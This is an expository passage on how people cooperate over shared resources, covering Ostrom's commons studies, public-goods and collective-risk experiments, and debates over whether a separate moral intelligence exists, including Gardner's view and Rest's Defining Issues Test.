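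They also have to decide what counts as doing the same thing. If one fisher has a small boat and another a large one, should each imagine everyone catching ten fish, or everyone catching a tenth of what their boat can hold? John Roemer, in *How We Cooperate* (2019), suggests that each should ask whether she would like everyone to change what they do by the same proportion. The owners of the eight unprofitable boats in Gordon's fishery would all like everyone to fish half as much. Once everyone did, nobody would want everyone to fish more or less, because total profit would be at its highest. This works even if one owner has three boats, but it leaves an unequal division as unequal as before.

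Roemer changes the question people ask when deciding what to do, but not what they want. Researchers have done the same with language models since 2024 by prompting them to universalise. In people, universalising is hard to distinguish from other motives by observing behaviour. Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger tried in a study published in 2024, using games in which altruism, dislike of inequality and universalising predict different choices. Their volunteers varied widely. A Kantian concern helped to explain their choices, but so did their feelings about being ahead of or behind the other player.

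## Experiments on people facing shared loss (since 1992)

Many people who share a fishery manage not to empty it, though few have ever calculated a discount factor. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected case studies of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared groups that had kept a resource going, some for centuries, with groups that had failed.

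### Ostrom's field cases

In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, a 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Hay was scarce, so the rule kept herds small without anyone having to work out how much grazing the pasture could sustain.

In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. During the 1970s they drew up a list of fishing sites and began drawing lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one site east until January, and then one site west, so everybody got a turn at the best sites. A fisher who found another boat on his site had good reason to object without waiting for an inspector, because he was losing that day's catch.

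Ostrom drew eight "design principles" from the groups that lasted:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
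- The government lets users organise themselves.
- Where the resource is part of a larger system, local groups belong to larger ones.

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) cites a large body of field research against the view, which Ostrom traces to Hardin, that users can't escape ruin by themselves. Government control often made things worse. Many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s, which cancelled local rules, but they lacked the money and staff to monitor what they had taken over, so in practice anyone could take what they wanted. In Nepal, a study of more than a hundred irrigation systems found that farmers who ran their own crude works of mud, rock and sticks grew more than farmers served by concrete and iron works under a national agency.

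Comparisons like these can mislead, because villagers who trust one another may be better at both keeping rules and maintaining canals. The villagers' motives are also hard to identify, because most of them expected to deal with the same neighbours the next year, and self-interested people who think ahead might also show restraint in that situation.

### Talk and fines in a laboratory commons

In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time. Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* by letting some groups talk, others impose fines on each other, and others do both.

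Each group had eight members. In every round each member divided 10 tokens, or 25 in some groups, between two investments. One paid a fixed 5 cents a token. The other worked like a fishery, because each token in it earned less as the group put more in. With *X* tokens in it altogether, each earned 23 − *X*/4 cents, so the group's surplus over the fixed investment was

*X* × (18 − *X*/4).

The surplus is greatest, at 324 cents, when the group puts in 36 tokens. Eight egoists who calculated correctly would put in 8 each, or 64 altogether, and their surplus would fall to 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. At 72 tokens the surplus is zero, like the profit in Gordon's fishery. The stakes were small, since a player with ten tokens would make about 91 cents a round if the group managed the resource perfectly and 66 cents at the egoists' equilibrium.

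Ostrom reports that when players could neither talk nor fine anyone, groups whose players had 10 tokens each got 37 per cent of the maximum surplus on average, very close to what egoists would get. With 25 tokens each, groups got −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better to leave the shared resource alone. Selfishness alone doesn't explain the 25-token result, because competent egoists have the same equilibrium with 25 tokens as with 10 and would have done better.

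The researchers then let some groups talk face to face before every round. Nobody could enforce a promise, and decisions stayed private. Groups with 10 tokens each now got almost all of the possible surplus, and groups with 25 tokens each got about 73 per cent of it. Perhaps the 25-token groups got less because cheating was more tempting. If the others kept to their share of the 36 tokens, a player who put in all her tokens could nearly double her surplus if she had 10, and multiply it by about two and a half if she had 25.

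Fines worked poorly when players could not talk. Players paid a fee to fine others more often than a selfish player would. The average surplus rose from 21 to 37 per cent of the maximum, but fees and fines reduced it to 9 per cent. Groups that talked once and then chose to set up a system of fines did much better. They got 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after paying for the fines, and broke their agreements in only about 4 per cent of decisions. Groups that talked once and voted against fines got 56 per cent. Only a handful of groups faced this choice, and the more cooperative ones may have been more willing to accept fines, so the fines may have had less effect than the difference suggests.

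In a later computer game, players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens that grew back if enough remained. The title of *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) indicates that talking again did more good than punishing. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Ostrom said that isolated, anonymous people take too much and that just letting them talk reduces the damage, contrary to game theorists' predictions.

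Talking may help players discover that 36 tokens is the best total, which would be useful to egoists as well. It may also help them learn whom to trust, or make them feel bound by what they have said. Discovering the best total can't be the whole explanation, because an egoist who knew it would still put in more than her share.

### Paying to punish

Ostrom's subjects played with the same people for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so even a selfish player might have had reason to fine someone. Fehr and Gächter tried to remove that reason in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). Their 112 subjects were students in Zurich from fields other than economics, and they earned about $32 each for two hours.

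They played in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to each of the four members, including the giver. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and raised the group's total by 0.6. As with the caps, keeping everything was the dominant choice.

In another ten rounds, players saw what each of the others had given and could assign punishment points. Each point cut the other player's earnings from that round by 10 per cent. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Some players stayed in the same group throughout, but the computer reshuffled the order on the screen so that nobody could track another member from round to round. Others joined a new, randomly drawn group every round. Everybody knew when the rounds would end.

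| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

If all the players had been egoists and had known this about one another, the right-hand column would have matched the left. An egoist would not punish anyone in the last round, because she would gain nothing by it. Knowing this, nobody would give anything in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it did when Rose and Bill had ten exchanges.

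Players punished one another often, and more heavily the further someone's contribution fell below the average. In groups whose members stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received about 6.8 punishment points. Far fewer points would have deterred a selfish player who expected them. If the other three members each give 20 tokens, she earns 44 by giving nothing and 32 by giving everything. Three points would cut the 44 to 30.8, so giving everything becomes the better choice if each of the others assigns her one point, which costs them 1 token each.

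Players who contributed less than everything they had and were punished gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases in the lasting groups and 78 per cent in the others. An egoist can behave very well in such a group only if other members will pay to punish her.

Punishment at first left groups poorer, because the fines and fees exceeded the gains from extra contributions. Fehr and Gächter found a gain of about 20 per cent by the last round in groups that stayed together and 10 per cent in the others. In 2008 Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran a similar game for fifty rounds, and the groups that could punish earned much more than those that could not.

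In another 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game with students in sixteen places. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to under 6 in Athens. In the less cooperative places, many players punished people who had contributed more than they did, perhaps in revenge. Nikos Nikiforakis found in the same year that when players could punish whoever had punished them, they became less willing to punish free-riders, and cooperation broke down. Punishment helps most where people already broadly agree about who deserves it.

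Researchers also disagree about how much concern for others these games reveal. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher and two colleagues asked 44 students to state in advance what they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half would give more if the others did, and about 30 per cent would give nothing regardless. But in 2016 Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, and many still gave more when the computers did. Some apparent cooperators had probably misunderstood the game. Misunderstanding does not easily explain, though, why people pay to punish free-riders and choose whom to punish by how little each person gave.

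### Who pays for the punishment?

If one member of a lasting group of four gives nothing, another could spend 4 tokens to assign the free-rider three punishment points. If that made the free-rider give all 20 tokens from then on, the punisher would gain 8 tokens in every later round, which may be a very good investment even for an egoist. But she would gain the same 8 if one of the other two members paid for the punishment, so she would rather leave it to them, and if they all think like this, nobody punishes.

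Punishment that makes people cooperate is itself a public good, since it benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't contribute to it. The resulting temptation to let others do the punishing is called the second-order free-rider problem. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi stated the difficulty in the title of a 1986 paper, "The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good". Anyone who hopes to control egoists through threats from other egoists has to explain why those making the threats would carry them out.

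The problem is harder still when the punisher will never meet the free-rider again. An egoist then has no reason to punish, because only strangers will benefit if the free-rider reforms. Fehr and Gächter also ran games in which no two players could meet twice, and people punished about as much as in the randomly mixed groups.

One proposal is to punish people who fail to punish. The folk theorem allows this to work among egoists who deal with each other indefinitely, but each further threat depends on everyone expecting somebody to carry it out. In 2012 Arne Traulsen and colleagues let players choose between punishing free-riders themselves and paying in advance into a fund that would punish them, much as taxpayers support a police force. Most players chose the fund if it also penalised people who contributed to the shared project but not to the fund. An egoist will pay into such a fund once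 it is running, provided the penalty exceeds the fee. Someone still has to set it up, and Kant's devils had a similar problem in founding a state.

Another solution is to make punishing easy or profitable. Economists David Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen showed in 1989 that if a group can expel defectors, selfish players can cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma except the last. Ostrom described farmers who take turns to draw water from a canal. Each would like to run over time, but the next farmer is already waiting to start, so they watch each other with almost no extra effort. In some Japanese villages, the guards who patrolled the common forest could demand money and saké from rule-breakers they caught.

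These arrangements work only if someone can see the offence and gains by stopping it. A farmer notices when his own water is late, but he gains nothing by stopping someone else from poisoning groundwater that people will drink in eighty years.

### A danger spread too thinly to deter

Egoists do not always need less policing when a disaster would hurt them badly, as an invented example shows. Each of a million agents can gain 100 by doing something that adds a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster. The disaster would cause every agent to lose 10 million.

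For each agent, the expected loss from her own act is at most

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

She gains 100 and loses at most 10, so she acts. The same is true of everyone else. If all million act, and each act independently has its one-in-a-million chance of causing the disaster, the chance that it happens is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Each agent has then gained 100 and can expect to lose about 6.3 million. This can happen even if nobody miscalculates or underestimates the disaster. An agent who knows that everyone else will act has even less reason to stop, because the disaster will probably happen anyway and her own act adds less than 4 to her expected loss.

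Making the disaster worse does little to deter egoists. The loss to each agent would have to exceed 100 million before the first agent preferred to hold back, and if everyone else were acting, it would have to exceed about 270 million. Like Lloyd's herdsman, an egoist ignores most of the harm she does. Her act can add as much as 10 to every other agent's expected loss as well as her own, nearly 10 million in total.

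Even slight concern for others would stop her. If she counted each stranger's loss as worth only a ten-thousandth of her own, she would put the harm to others at several hundred and give up the 100. A fine would also work if she expected it to cost her 100 or more. All the agents would vote for such a fine, since each would give up 100 to avoid an expected loss of millions. But the authorities would have to punish the act itself, without waiting for the disaster.

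### Six players and a shared target

In smaller groups, one person's decision can make much more difference. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether a group can reach a shared target when every member suffers if it fails. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If it did not, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the version. Ten groups played each version.

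An equal share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. The table compares what a player could expect if everyone gave that much and if nobody gave anything.

| Risk of losing everything | Expected money if all give €20 | Expected money if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | None |

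At a 90 per cent risk of loss, the game is like a stag hunt. A player who expects the others to give exactly their share should give hers too, since falling short would leave her with at most €4 on average. If she expects the others to give nothing, she should also give nothing, because she can't raise €120 alone. Groups of egoists who trusted one another enough would all have reached the target, but half the groups failed, most of them narrowly.

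These near misses were very bad decisions. Suppose a group is €12 short before the last round and each player has €22 left. Three players could close the gap by giving €4 each, and they would still keep €18 each. If the group fails, each player can expect to keep only €2.20. But everyone would rather have three others pay. Players who had given more than their share may also have been unwilling to rescue those who had given less, even though refusing would probably cost them their own money.

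At a 50 per cent risk of loss, an egoist who cares only about her average winnings is indifferent at the start. Someone who dislikes risk should prefer the certain €20. Finishing also becomes more attractive as the group makes progress. A player who has given €10 has €30 left. She can expect €15 if she stops, or €20 if she and the others each give another €10. Nine of the ten groups still failed, so they did worse than cautious egoists who trusted one another would have done.

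When the risk of loss was 10 per cent, contributing was against a player's self-interest, and no group reached the target. But players still gave, on average, more than half of what they needed. Some may have given because the researchers had promised to spend the climate account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, or because they expected others to give.

Later experiments changed who the players were and what they could say. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the 90 per cent version alongside games in which players started with anything from €20 to €60. Players who started with less tended to give a larger share of their money. A later study of the same kind of game is titled *When Fairness Is Not Enough: The Disproportionate Contributions of the Poor in a Collective Action Problem*. A group can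 therefore avert a disaster while its poorest members pay much of the cost.

In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought the game would go. This had no effect on genuine free-riders, but it helped groups succeed by keeping cooperative players from giving up when the group fell behind.

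### When nobody knows where the edge is

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment on what happens when people, unlike Milinski's players, don't know exactly how much they have to raise. Players were in groups of ten, and each had 20 chips to contribute or keep. Contributing cost 10 cents a chip for the first ten chips and €1 a chip for the rest. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group.

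In one version, the players knew that everybody would lose €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips. If all ten players give 15 chips, each pays €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the loss. If one player gives nothing instead, she saves €6, but the group misses the threshold and she loses more than €15. The known threshold therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a player gives her chips if she expects the others to give theirs.

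In another version, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200 chips, all equally likely, and the players learned which only after they had contributed. Once the group has given 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to each player, or 20 cents with the ordinary return. An egoist will not pay €1 for this, although it is worth €2 to the ten players together. Below 100 chips, another chip does not lower the chance of disaster, and it returns 5 cents for the 10 it cost. If nobody else gives anything, an egoist gives nothing either, and the group again faces a prisoner's dilemma.

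Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the disaster, but those that didn't gave far too little, even though they had proposed a target and pledged amounts towards it before contributing. In a third version, the size of the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. This uncertainty did much less harm, because giving 15 chips was still a player's best reply if the others gave theirs.

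Barrett and Dannenberg followed this up in 2014 with narrower ranges for the threshold. With the payoffs above, a chip that costs €1 is worth giving only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 6 percentage points, which requires a range narrower than about 16 chips. Behaviour changed sharply with the amount of uncertainty, and groups often succeeded when the uncertainty was small. Egoists might therefore cooperate if better measurements were available, without changing what they care about, but only if those measurements located the threshold quite precisely.

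*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises several experiments with similar results. When players know the threshold for catastrophe, they can coordinate to stay on the safe side of it, but when they don't, catastrophe is almost certain. People still cooperate more under an uncertain threshold than under none. Outside the laboratory, people who share a fish stock seldom know exactly how small it can get before it collapses.

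### A minority that empties the pool

In all these experiments, the people who held back could hope to benefit themselves. Hauser, Rand and colleagues removed that possibility in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). They recruited Americans online and put them into groups of five, which they called generations. Each person could take up to 20 units from a shared pool, so a generation could take up to 100. If a generation took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for the next one. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

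The stakes were small. Everyone received $0.50 for taking part, and anyone who took all 20 units earned another $1. Taking a fair share of 10 units instead meant giving up $0.50 for strangers who could never return the favour, so a perfectly patient, well-informed egoist would take 20.

When players decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer, but in most groups a minority took enough to deplete the pool. Only 4 of the 18 pools that had a second generation were full when it began. Two were full at the start of the third generation and none at the start of the fourth.

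The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If each of five people has a 68 per cent chance of taking a fair share, the chance that all five will do so is about 15 per cent. If one person takes 20 units, the other four must cut their average to 7.5 to avoid exhausting the pool, so the group can fail even when a large majority have good motives.

The researchers then had each generation vote. Every member proposed an amount, and all five received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived for as long as their games lasted. If 68 per cent of people proposed a fair share, as before, the chance that at least three of five would do so is about 81 per cent. With voting, the rate rose to 88 per cent, which raises that chance to nearly 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think voting reassured people who were willing to hold back if others did, because nobody else could take more than they did.

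Hardin had recommended coercion agreed to by a majority, and in an ordinary commons egoists would vote for it. In this game they would vote to take 20 units each, since restraint would leave them with fewer units and bring them no benefit. The vote saved the pools because most of the voters were not egoists. With three egoists in a group of five, the vote would have forced the other two to help empty the pool.

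The vote also had to bind everyone. In another version, three members were bound by a vote among themselves, while the other two took what they liked. The researchers simulated long sequences of generations by drawing at random from the decisions participants had made. After fifteen generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived when the vote bound all five members, but only 1.5 per cent survived when it bound three.

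Voting still preserved pools fairly well when restraint required a larger sacrifice. Lowering the amount a generation could safely take by 10 units reduced a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points, and lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced it by about 5 points. The players had passed two tests of whether they understood the rules, which only about half of the people who tried passed, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here than in the games people played with computers. But the players may differ from other people in other ways, and they might have voted differently with a year's income at stake.

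Hauser and colleagues also report that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies, even after adjusting for income and several other differences. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because countries differ in too many ways to single out voting as the cause. An essay published by the Oxford Uehiro Centre leaves open whether voting makes more people feel responsible for the future or gives people who already feel responsible the confidence to act. The experiment suggests that confidence is part of the explanation, since a majority cooperated even without a vote.

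Another way to protect later generations is to give people a personal stake in them. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar game in which some participants had a 50 per cent chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next generation. They left more of it, as one would expect even of egoists. But the effect disappeared when participants heard a recording of people chatting. The researchers suggest that the sound made the group seem larger, and that people in a large group expect less of what they save to come back to them or their descendants.

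## The search for a separate moral intelligence (since 1983)

In Hauser and colleagues' game, about two-thirds of the people who decided individually took no more than a fair share, although taking more would have earned them money. They may have been better than the others at seeing what was at stake, or cared more about strangers. If the difference is an ability, psychologists should be able to define it, measure it and distinguish it from general intelligence.

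### What would make it an intelligence

In 1983 Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that people have several fairly independent intelligences. He listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily, spatial, interpersonal (understanding other people) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, for telling apart plants, animals and other natural things. Gardner (2011), in *Frames of Mind*, a reissue of the 1983 book, gives eight signs that an ability belongs on the list:

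- Brain damage can destroy it, or spare it, separately from other abilities.
- Some people, such as prodigies, are exceptional at it but not at other things.
- It has a core operation, such as sensitivity to pitch in music.
- It develops along a recognisable path from novice to expert.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments suggest that it works independently of other abilities.
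- Tests of it correlate more with one another than with tests of other abilities.
- People can express it in symbols, such as words or musical notation.

A candidate intelligence doesn't need to show all eight signs. Gardner admits that choosing intelligences is closer to an artistic judgement than to a scientific assessment, although he publishes his reasons so that others can check them. *Howard Gardner, multiple intelligences and education* reports the philosopher John White's complaint that he could not find an explanation in Gardner's writings of why these signs matter.

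Psychologists who design mental tests have a narrower standard. An intelligence test needs questions with better and worse answers. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a historical review, cites Barlow's view that people show intelligence chiefly by reaching the right answer. The test's scores must also be reasonably consistent and predict something that the general factor of intelligence does not.

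Researchers can check the last requirement with a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things are related among people who are equal on a third. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Suppose that scores on a moral test correlate 0.3 with keeping agreements, that verbal ability correlates 0.6 with the moral test, and that verbal ability correlates 0.5 with keeping agreements. The partial correlation between the moral test and keeping agreements is

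(0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)) = 0.

Among people with equal verbal ability, the moral test does not predict who keeps agreements, although it looked useful before verbal ability was taken into account. If verbal ability correlated only 0.1 with keeping agreements, the test's partial correlation with keeping them would be about 0.3, and the test would improve on a prediction from verbal ability alone.

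Several of Gardner's intelligences do badly by this standard. In 2006 Beth Visser and two colleagues gave 200 adults two tests for each of his eight intelligences, and found that scores on most of the tests of intellectual abilities depended heavily on the general factor. An ability could therefore meet Gardner's criteria without psychometricians accepting it as a separate intelligence.

### Why Gardner left morality out

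In *Intelligence Reframed* (1999), Gardner devoted a chapter to the question "Is There a Moral Intelligence?" and answered no. Some of his reasons are better than others.

One objection to a separate moral intelligence is that people disagree about what is right. In *Who Owns Intelligence?* (1999), Howard Gardner says that a test of moral intelligence would have to take sides on abortion, capital punishment and holy wars. But people who disagree about capital punishment can still agree that one person has noticed who will be harmed by a decision and another has not. A test could measure that without taking sides.

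He also points out that people's moral reasoning often doesn't match their conduct. Many people who hid Jews during the Second World War had little education, while eight of the fourteen men who planned the Final Solution held doctorates from major European universities. Gardner thinks Hitler and Stalin probably knew what their cultures considered moral, but either did not care or had adopted their own codes. These cases suggest that education doesn't make people good, but they are weaker evidence about whether a separate moral ability exists, since someone might have the ability and not use it.

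His best reason, given in a passage that *Howard Gardner, multiple intelligences and education* quotes, is that the central component of morality is a sense of personal agency and a personal stake in how one treats others. A moral person may need linguistic, logical and personal intelligences, but being moral is a matter of character and will and "is not, in itself, an intelligence". This is a good argument against defining moral intelligence to include acting well, because two people with the same understanding could then have different amounts of moral intelligence.

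The argument does not rule out a narrower ability to notice and judge. Elsewhere in the 1999 book, Gardner says the key question is whether there is a skill in the moral realm independent of the uses people make of it. A swindler, for example, might be unusually good at foreseeing what his victims will consider unfair, and use this to keep them from complaining until he has gone. Gardner would probably attribute this skill to interpersonal intelligence, so anyone proposing a separate moral intelligence has to explain what other ability the swindler has.

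Gardner treats all his intelligences as value-neutral in this way. He had already acknowledged in *Frames of Mind* that people can use them for "highly nefarious purposes". In *on the three faces of intelligence* (Gardner, 2002), he distinguishes intelligence as a capacity of the whole species, as a trait that differs between people, and as a quality of particular acts, such as the pianist Alfred Brendel's interpretations. He says we need to know the agent's own goals and values to call an act intelligent. He could dislike one of Brendel's interpretations and still agree it was intelligent, given what Brendel was trying to achieve. By the same reasoning, a skipper who falsifies his logbook could be acting very intelligently.

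The philosopher of education Doug Blomberg (2005), in *Why existential intelligence doesn't quite make the grade*, objects that this leaves out what matters most. His argument has three main parts:

1. Gardner defines an intelligence partly by its use in making things that a culture values, so he has already let values in.
2. People disagree about standards in every field. A clinician and a tribal shaman disagree about healing as deeply as a Catholic ethicist and a utilitarian disagree about morality, but Gardner excludes only morality on these grounds.
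3. Choosing good ends is itself intelligent. Aristotle called this practical wisdom, and a theory that covers only calculation has no place for it.

The first two points damage Gardner's argument from disagreement, since music and medicine have contested standards too. The third is harder to assess. Deliberating well about how to live is difficult and seems to involve some intelligence. But an egoist could deliberate just as carefully and still put herself first, as Sidgwick thought. Blomberg would have to show that she had reasoned badly, but he mostly argues that a theory without values will not give us peace and justice. That may well be true, but it is a reason to teach values, not to call them intelligence. Robert Sternberg has since tried to meet the objection by redefining intelligence.

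Gardner has not changed his mind. In *Intertwining Multiple Intelligences and Good Work*, he says that Nelson Mandela and Slobodan Milosevic both had plenty of interpersonal intelligence, and that from now on he will ask anyone who writes to him about an intelligence what they want to use it for. In *Multiple Intelligences* (Gardner, 2023), he again calls the intelligences value-neutral and says we should judge people by how they use them. In an interview, *Multiple Intelligences in 2026* (Gardner, 2026), he was asked about a Chinese word for intelligence that combines reason, emotion and ethical judgement. He replied that this was clearly not what he meant, because he sees emotions and ethics as separate domains. He added that he had not revisited the eight signs and no longer assesses new candidates, though others are welcome to apply his criteria.

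### The rival proposals

The term "moral intelligence" was in use by 1997, when the child psychiatrist Robert Coles published *The Moral Intelligence of Children*. *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* lists a chapter by Gardner from the same year called "Is there a moral intelligence?" People often credit the term to Doug Lennick and Fred Kiel, who used it as the title of a business book in 2005.

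Coles told stories about children rather than proposing a test, and argued that they learn how to treat people mainly by watching adults. He had explained in a 1995 essay why intellect on its own worried him. One of his students at Harvard cleaned other students' rooms to pay her way, and a young man whose room she cleaned kept propositioning her. She was sure he had got top marks in the two moral reasoning courses they had taken together. She asked Coles how anyone teaches people to *be* good.

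| Proposal | What it includes | Ability or virtue? |
|---|---|---|
| Coles (1997) | Learning to treat others with kindness and respect | Mostly character |
| Michele Borba (2001) | Empathy, conscience, self-control, respect, kindness, tolerance, fairness | Virtues |
| Lennick and Kiel (2005) | Integrity, responsibility, compassion, forgiveness | Virtues, though the definition describes an ability |
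| Carmen Tanner and Markus Christen (2014) | Moral standards, commitment, sensitivity, problem solving, resoluteness | Both |

Borba, an educational psychologist writing for parents, defines moral intelligence as understanding right from wrong, having strong convictions and acting on them. By her definition, the young man in Coles's story had very little of it, whatever his marks were.

Lennick and Kiel define moral intelligence as the mental capacity to work out how universal principles should apply to our values, goals and actions. In their questionnaire, people rate how well statements about keeping promises, admitting mistakes and caring for others describe them. These ratings don't measure that capacity, because the questionnaire has no wrong answers. Hume's knave could give himself the highest score, and an unusually honest person might score lower because she remembers her lapses.

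They promise better business performance in their subtitle. But an egoist will also show integrity where it is profitable, so good conduct at work is weak evidence that someone has the virtues on their list.

Tanner and Christen come closest to describing something psychologists could test as an ability. Sensitivity means recognising that a situation raises a moral issue, and problem solving means finding a way to deal with it. Some people may do both better than others. But commitment means giving moral goals priority, and resoluteness means persisting when this is difficult. Combining all four in one score would hide the difference between a fisher who doesn't realise she is harming her neighbours and one who realises it and doesn't care.

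### Rest's four components

Tanner and Christen's framework builds on earlier work by the psychologist James Rest, who argued in the 1980s that a moral act depends on four processes. A fisher who leaves a netful in the water has to:

1. notice that taking it would affect other people (moral sensitivity);
2. judge that taking it would be wrong (moral judgement);
3. give this more weight than the money (moral motivation);
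4. carry out the decision even when she is tired or her crew complains (moral character).

A person can fail at any one of Rest's four components and succeed at the others. The first two look like abilities, the third is a motive, and the fourth is mostly strength of will, which an egoist also needs to keep to her plans. The components therefore divide up moral conduct, and Rest did not claim that they make up a single intelligence.

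His best-known test, the Defining Issues Test, covers only the second. It grew out of the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed people about moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons into stages. People at the lowest stages appeal to punishment and personal gain. Those at the conventional stages appeal to law, order and other people's expectations, and those at the postconventional stages appeal to principles they can use to judge laws.

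Rest replaced the interview with multiple choice. In one of his stories, a man called Heinz wonders whether to steal a drug that might save his dying wife. Participants say whether he should, or that they can't decide, and then rate twelve considerations by importance. One is about upholding the community's laws, and another is about the values that should govern how people treat each other. Rest also included some meaningless items that sound impressive, to catch people who choose items for how they sound.

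Participants then rank the four most important items, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score is the percentage of points that go to postconventional items. Someone who ranks such items first and third in every story gets 6 of the 10 points for each, a score of 60. Participants' answers about whether Heinz should steal the drug do not affect the score. In Rest's published figures, American junior high school pupils averaged about 22, college students about 42, and doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science about 65.

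Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, defend this method against Kohlberg's objection that ratings and rankings were "quick and dirty". They argue that people often can't explain how they reached a judgement, and find it easier to recognise good reasoning than to produce it. Rest and colleagues also suspect that the interviewer's theory influences interviews, since Kohlberg's interviewees sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists.

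Hume's knave could do very well on such a test without being honest, because he understands exactly why a society needs honest people. In studies of behaviour, the scores usually correlate modestly with what people do (around 0.3), which leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

### Does the test measure more than verbal ability?

The items in the Defining Issues Test are abstract and wordy, so a clever reader may do well simply by understanding them. The psychologist David Lykken suspected this, and Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) investigated it in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* In two studies, adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent of intellectual ability scored higher than both their average-ability peers and college freshmen four or five years older.

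Their verbal ability appeared to explain this advantage. The researchers found no good evidence that the test measured anything distinct from verbal ability, and they advised others to measure the two together. On this evidence, the test does not meet the requirement to predict something new.

Rest's group disagreed. In 1999 Stephen Thoma and colleagues, including Rest, reviewed studies that had controlled for verbal ability and concluded that the test still helped to predict other things, such as people's views on public controversies. This is a fair reply to the claim that the test measures only verbal ability. But the extra information might be about a person's politics instead of her ability.

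Nicholas Emler and two colleagues made that case in 1983. They asked students to answer the test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a radical or a conservative would. Right-wing and moderate students raised their scores when they answered as radicals. People can't raise an IQ score by pretending to be cleverer. These students could evidently recognise postconventional reasons but had chosen not to rank them highly, so their low scores reflected what they valued. Thoma and colleagues replied that political attitudes don't account for all of the test's predictions, but the experiment is hard to reconcile with treating the score as a pure measure of ability.

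### What children know and what they would feel

Developmental research suggests that children acquire moral knowledge before the motive to act on it. Young children can explain why stealing is wrong, but until about age 7 or 8 they typically expect a child who steals to feel good about it.

Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, asked whether more intelligent children are further along in their moral development. They tested 129 German children between 6 and 8 years old, about half from programmes for gifted pupils. The intelligence test used only figures and patterns, so verbal skill gave no direct advantage. IQ scores ranged from 82 to 145.

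Each child heard four stories, in which someone refused to share with a needy child, stole sweets, hid another child's property or picked on somebody. The children said whether the act was okay and why, then how they would feel if they had done it and why. A child scored 0 for moral motivation on a story if they expected to feel good for non-moral reasons, 1 if they expected to feel bad for a non-moral reason, such as being caught, and 2 if they expected to feel bad for a moral reason, such as the harm to the other child.

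Intelligence did not correlate significantly with moral development in any of the stories. With 129 children, the researchers had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.2, so they may have missed a weak link. They also asked about imagined feelings, and a child who says she would feel terrible about stealing sweets might steal them anyway.

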